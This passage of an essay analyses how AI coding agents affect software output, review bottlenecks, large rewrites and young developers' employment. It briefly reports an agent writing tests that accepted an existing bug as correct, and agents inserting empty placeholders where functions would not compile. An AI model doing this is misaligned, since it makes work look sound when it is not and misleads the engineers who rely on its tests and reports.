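The drop from 180% to 30% may also exaggerate how much of the gain is lost before release. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers had to leave out everyone with no releases in the weeks before adoption, about 87% of the developers. The remaining group is probably more active than average, and active developers gain less in percentage terms. But Demirer and colleagues found the same decline at different levels of activity, so the exclusion explains only part of the drop.

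The release count also includes at most one release per project per week, however much the release contains. A team that publishes a new version every Monday could double the number of features in each one without raising the count. Similarly, the number of projects doesn't rise when a developer does twice as much work on the same project.

### More apps, but no more use

App stores provide a check that doesn't depend on GitHub. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. New Google Play apps, after a long decline, bottomed out at about 42,000 a month in January 2025 and then recovered to 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

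Total use of the new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly stable for iPhone and Android apps and continued to fall for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86% during 2025.

The researchers go too far when they conclude that the extra apps did not even give people a better choice of niche products. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Users also have limited time, so good new apps may replace old ones without raising total use.

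The store data count new apps, so they also leave out much of what engineers do, such as improving existing apps and building software for a company's own use. The flat totals are good evidence against a wave of popular new consumer apps, but weak evidence about the value of engineering work in general.

### Why ten times the code may add little

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a bottleneck. Code needs other work before release, such as review and integration. If people don't do more of that work, the extra code waits in a queue.

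Suppose AI multiplies the code that reaches a stage by A, while human effort at that stage stays the same. The output of the stage then grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ measures how much the stage depends on incoming code, so a 1% increase in code initially raises output by θ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. When σ is close to zero, the stage needs code and effort in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs cars and drivers. When σ is 1 or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of effort.

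The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights for code and effort, ten times as much code gives

G = [0.5 × 10^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Output rises by 26%. A higher elasticity would change the result a great deal:

| Elasticity | Twice the code | Ten times the code | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +21% | +26% | +26% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +82% | +100% |
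| 0.75 | +39% | +155% | +700% |

At the estimated elasticity, the first doubling of code provides most of the possible gain. Going from ten times the code to an unlimited amount adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Equal weights make the example simple, but the weight that best fits the data is 0.75. Unlimited code would then raise the output of a single stage by 59%. A release is five stages away from a line of code, however, and the gain shrinks at each one. Applying the formula repeatedly to the autocomplete data gives these results:

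| Stage | Measured gain | Model's prediction | Prediction with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

The model fits fairly well, but the researchers chose two parameters to match five measurements, and they call it highly stylised. If the release counts leave out larger releases, the true elasticity is probably higher than 0.25 and the limit is probably less strict.

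Interactive agents also exceeded the limits in the last column, raising the number of files changed by 187%, commits by 109% and releases by 20%. According to the model, no amount of extra code could produce these increases on its own. Agents must therefore also have helped with later stages, or developers must have put more effort into those stages.

### What would loosen the limit

The calculation assumes human effort at the later stages stays fixed, but developers who write less code by hand have more time to review it. With equal weights and ten times the code, 50% more effort at the next stage would raise output by 89% instead of 26%, and twice the effort would raise it by 151%. A company can get this extra effort by moving people from writing to reviewing, hiring reviewers, or giving reviewers AI tools that make them faster.

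A tool also helps more if it starts work at a later stage, because its gains then pass through fewer bottlenecks. Background agents, which produce whole pull requests, raised the number of pull requests by 72% but the number of commits by only 34%. Fully automating a stage would remove its bottleneck only if people trusted the result without checking it.

An account by Microsoft's .NET team shows how quickly review can become the bottleneck. In January 2026, an engineer on the team used a phone during a flight to start nine pull requests with GitHub's background agent. Changes that complicated take 30 to 60 minutes each to review, so in a few hours the engineer created up to nine hours of work for colleagues. A week later, three of the nine were still open.

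### What moves to agents and what stays

According to the .NET team's records, the agent opened 878 pull requests between May 2025 and March 2026 in dotnet/runtime, the 14-million-line project at the core of Microsoft's .NET software platform. The team merged 68% of those it decided on, compared with 87% of pull requests from Microsoft's own developers.

| Type of task | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Removing old code | 85% |
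| Writing tests | 76% |
| Fixing bugs | 69% |
| Adding features | 65% |
| Improving performance | 55% |

The agent did best when someone could describe the change precisely in advance. It could write complicated performance code when told exactly what to do, but it was poor at judging whether a change made the program faster. It also struggled with a task that required choosing a design for several operating systems, and the team closed that pull request after more than 20 commits.

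Engineers chose tasks they thought suited the agent, so these rates would not apply to all of the team's work. People also often repaired the agent's work, adding their own commits to 52% of its merged pull requests, compared with about 10% of human ones. The agent's merged pull requests received a median of ten comments, and human ones received seven. After this checking, the team later reversed 0.6% of the agent's merged changes and 0.8% of the others, a difference too small to mean much.

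Preparation also made a large difference. At first, the agent could not download the packages it needed or build the project, and the team merged only 38% of its pull requests. After engineers fixed its access and wrote instructions, the share rose to 69%. Better models may explain some of the later rise, but a person who couldn't run the code would also have done badly.

Engineers can't simply hand testing over to agents. The .NET team found that the agent sometimes wrote tests that treated an existing bug as correct behaviour. Such a test makes the code look safer than it is and will fail when somebody fixes the bug.

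OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team* recommends a similar division of work. It is advice from a company that sells a coding agent, not a measurement of what teams do:

| Stage | Work for agents | Work for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Compare a specification with the code and point out gaps | Set priorities and decide on trade-offs |
| Building | Write the first version of a well-specified feature | Design new structures and settle unclear requirements |
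| Testing | Draft test cases | Make sure the tests check what users need |
| Review | Check each pull request first | Do the final review and decide whether to merge |
| Operation | Search logs and suggest fixes | Confirm the cause and approve the fix |

In both accounts, engineers remain responsible for the software they ship. The agent can't answer to a customer when something breaks, so somebody has to understand the change well enough to take responsibility for it.

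Usage data suggest that developers already leave agents to work alone for long stretches. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, examines a sample of GitHub Copilot activity from June 2026, with 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions. Users sent few messages, each of which started a long series of model and tool calls. Sessions averaged about 59 model calls. These counts don't show how much of the work was useful.

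### Two large rewrites

The most striking cases of 2026 are rewrites of existing programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the rewrite of Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript software. Its 535,496 lines were written in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and many of its crashes came from mistakes that Rust, a stricter language, would catch automatically. Sumner, who created Bun, used up to 64 Claude agents at a time to translate it into Rust in 11 days, which cost about $165,000 at standard prices.

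Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner's own work was very different from ordinary programming. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, tried the process on three files, and then watched the agents' output for problems. When agents substituted empty placeholders for functions that wouldn't compile, Sumner changed the instructions for the whole process instead of repairing each file.

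Nobody could carefully review a million new lines in that time. Two other agents checked each change only for faults, while Sumner read samples. The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. The team still found 19 new bugs later, which it fixed. Sumner is not a neutral source, because Anthropic owns Bun. But the new version is in real use. Willison (2026) found it, still unreleased, in an installed copy of Claude Code.

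GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in a similar way. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and spent about $120,000 on AI. The engineer estimated that the same work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

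Rewrites suit agents unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and its tests can check the result. Bun's creator also knew the code well enough to notice when the agents went wrong. A team building a new product has no finished version to copy, and often learns what users want only after they try it. These rewrites are a poor guide to ordinary projects because they show what agents can do when people can specify and test a job almost completely.

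They also don't show that each company saved a year of wages. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep the old code and fix its bugs one by one. The time saved is larger than the value gained, as with other work that people take on only because AI makes it quick. The new Bun does fix 128 bugs from the last Zig version, and it runs 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests.

### How much code Claude writes at Anthropic

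Anthropic's figures cover a whole company rather than one project. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to a securities filing reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026).

Neither number measures productivity. An engineer may spend hours deciding what to build and checking the result, and Claude would still count as the writer of the code. Agents also tend to write more lines than people for the same function. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before comes closer to measuring final output. A bottleneck would produce this kind of gap between 45 times the code and twice the pace, although a research company's progress also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments.

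### Hiring and pay

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses US records from the payroll company ADP. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, workers aged 22 to 25 saw a 13% relative decline in employment. Pay changed much less than employment.

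Agents can't have caused the first part of the decline, because young developers' employment started falling around the time ChatGPT came out, more than two years before agents came into wide use. Other causes may include US interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022 and made it more expensive for technology companies to fund new projects, and the heavy hiring many of those companies had done during the pandemic.

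Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to remove such effects by comparing occupations within the same company at the same time, so a shock that hits all of a company's staff equally can't explain the 13%. But higher interest rates may hurt software projects more than a company's other work, and a company that has overhired may stop hiring beginners before it stops hiring experienced staff. The comparison therefore makes an effect of AI more likely but doesn't prove it.

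*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) found a similar pattern in US résumés and job advertisements. Companies that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior workers relative to other companies, mostly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. However, companies that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in ways that also affect hiring.

By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024 in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which used Danish records from 11 occupations, including software development. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than about 1%. However, Denmark's labour market differs from that of the United States, and chatbots did much less of a programmer's work than agents do now.

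These employment figures end in 2025 at the latest, so they can't show how the agents of 2026 affected hiring. They are evidence that jobs for young developers in the United States declined, and AI is a plausible partial cause. They don't show a general fall in developers' employment or pay.

Any claim beyond this is a prediction. If each developer can produce 30% more finished software, a company that wants the same amount as before needs about 23% fewer developers. If lower costs lead the company to want 30% more software, it needs the same number of developers as before. The effect on employment therefore depends on how much more software customers and companies want, and the app-store data cover only part of that demand.

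Beginners seem more at risk than experienced engineers, because the .NET team's agent was best at tasks that beginners are often given, such as cleaning up code, writing tests and fixing small bugs. *Who is using AI to code?* also found that AI mainly benefited experienced developers. But companies need people who can review an agent's work, and engineers have traditionally learned that skill by writing and repairing code themselves. A company that stops hiring beginners may therefore end up with too few capable reviewers, even if it saves money at first.
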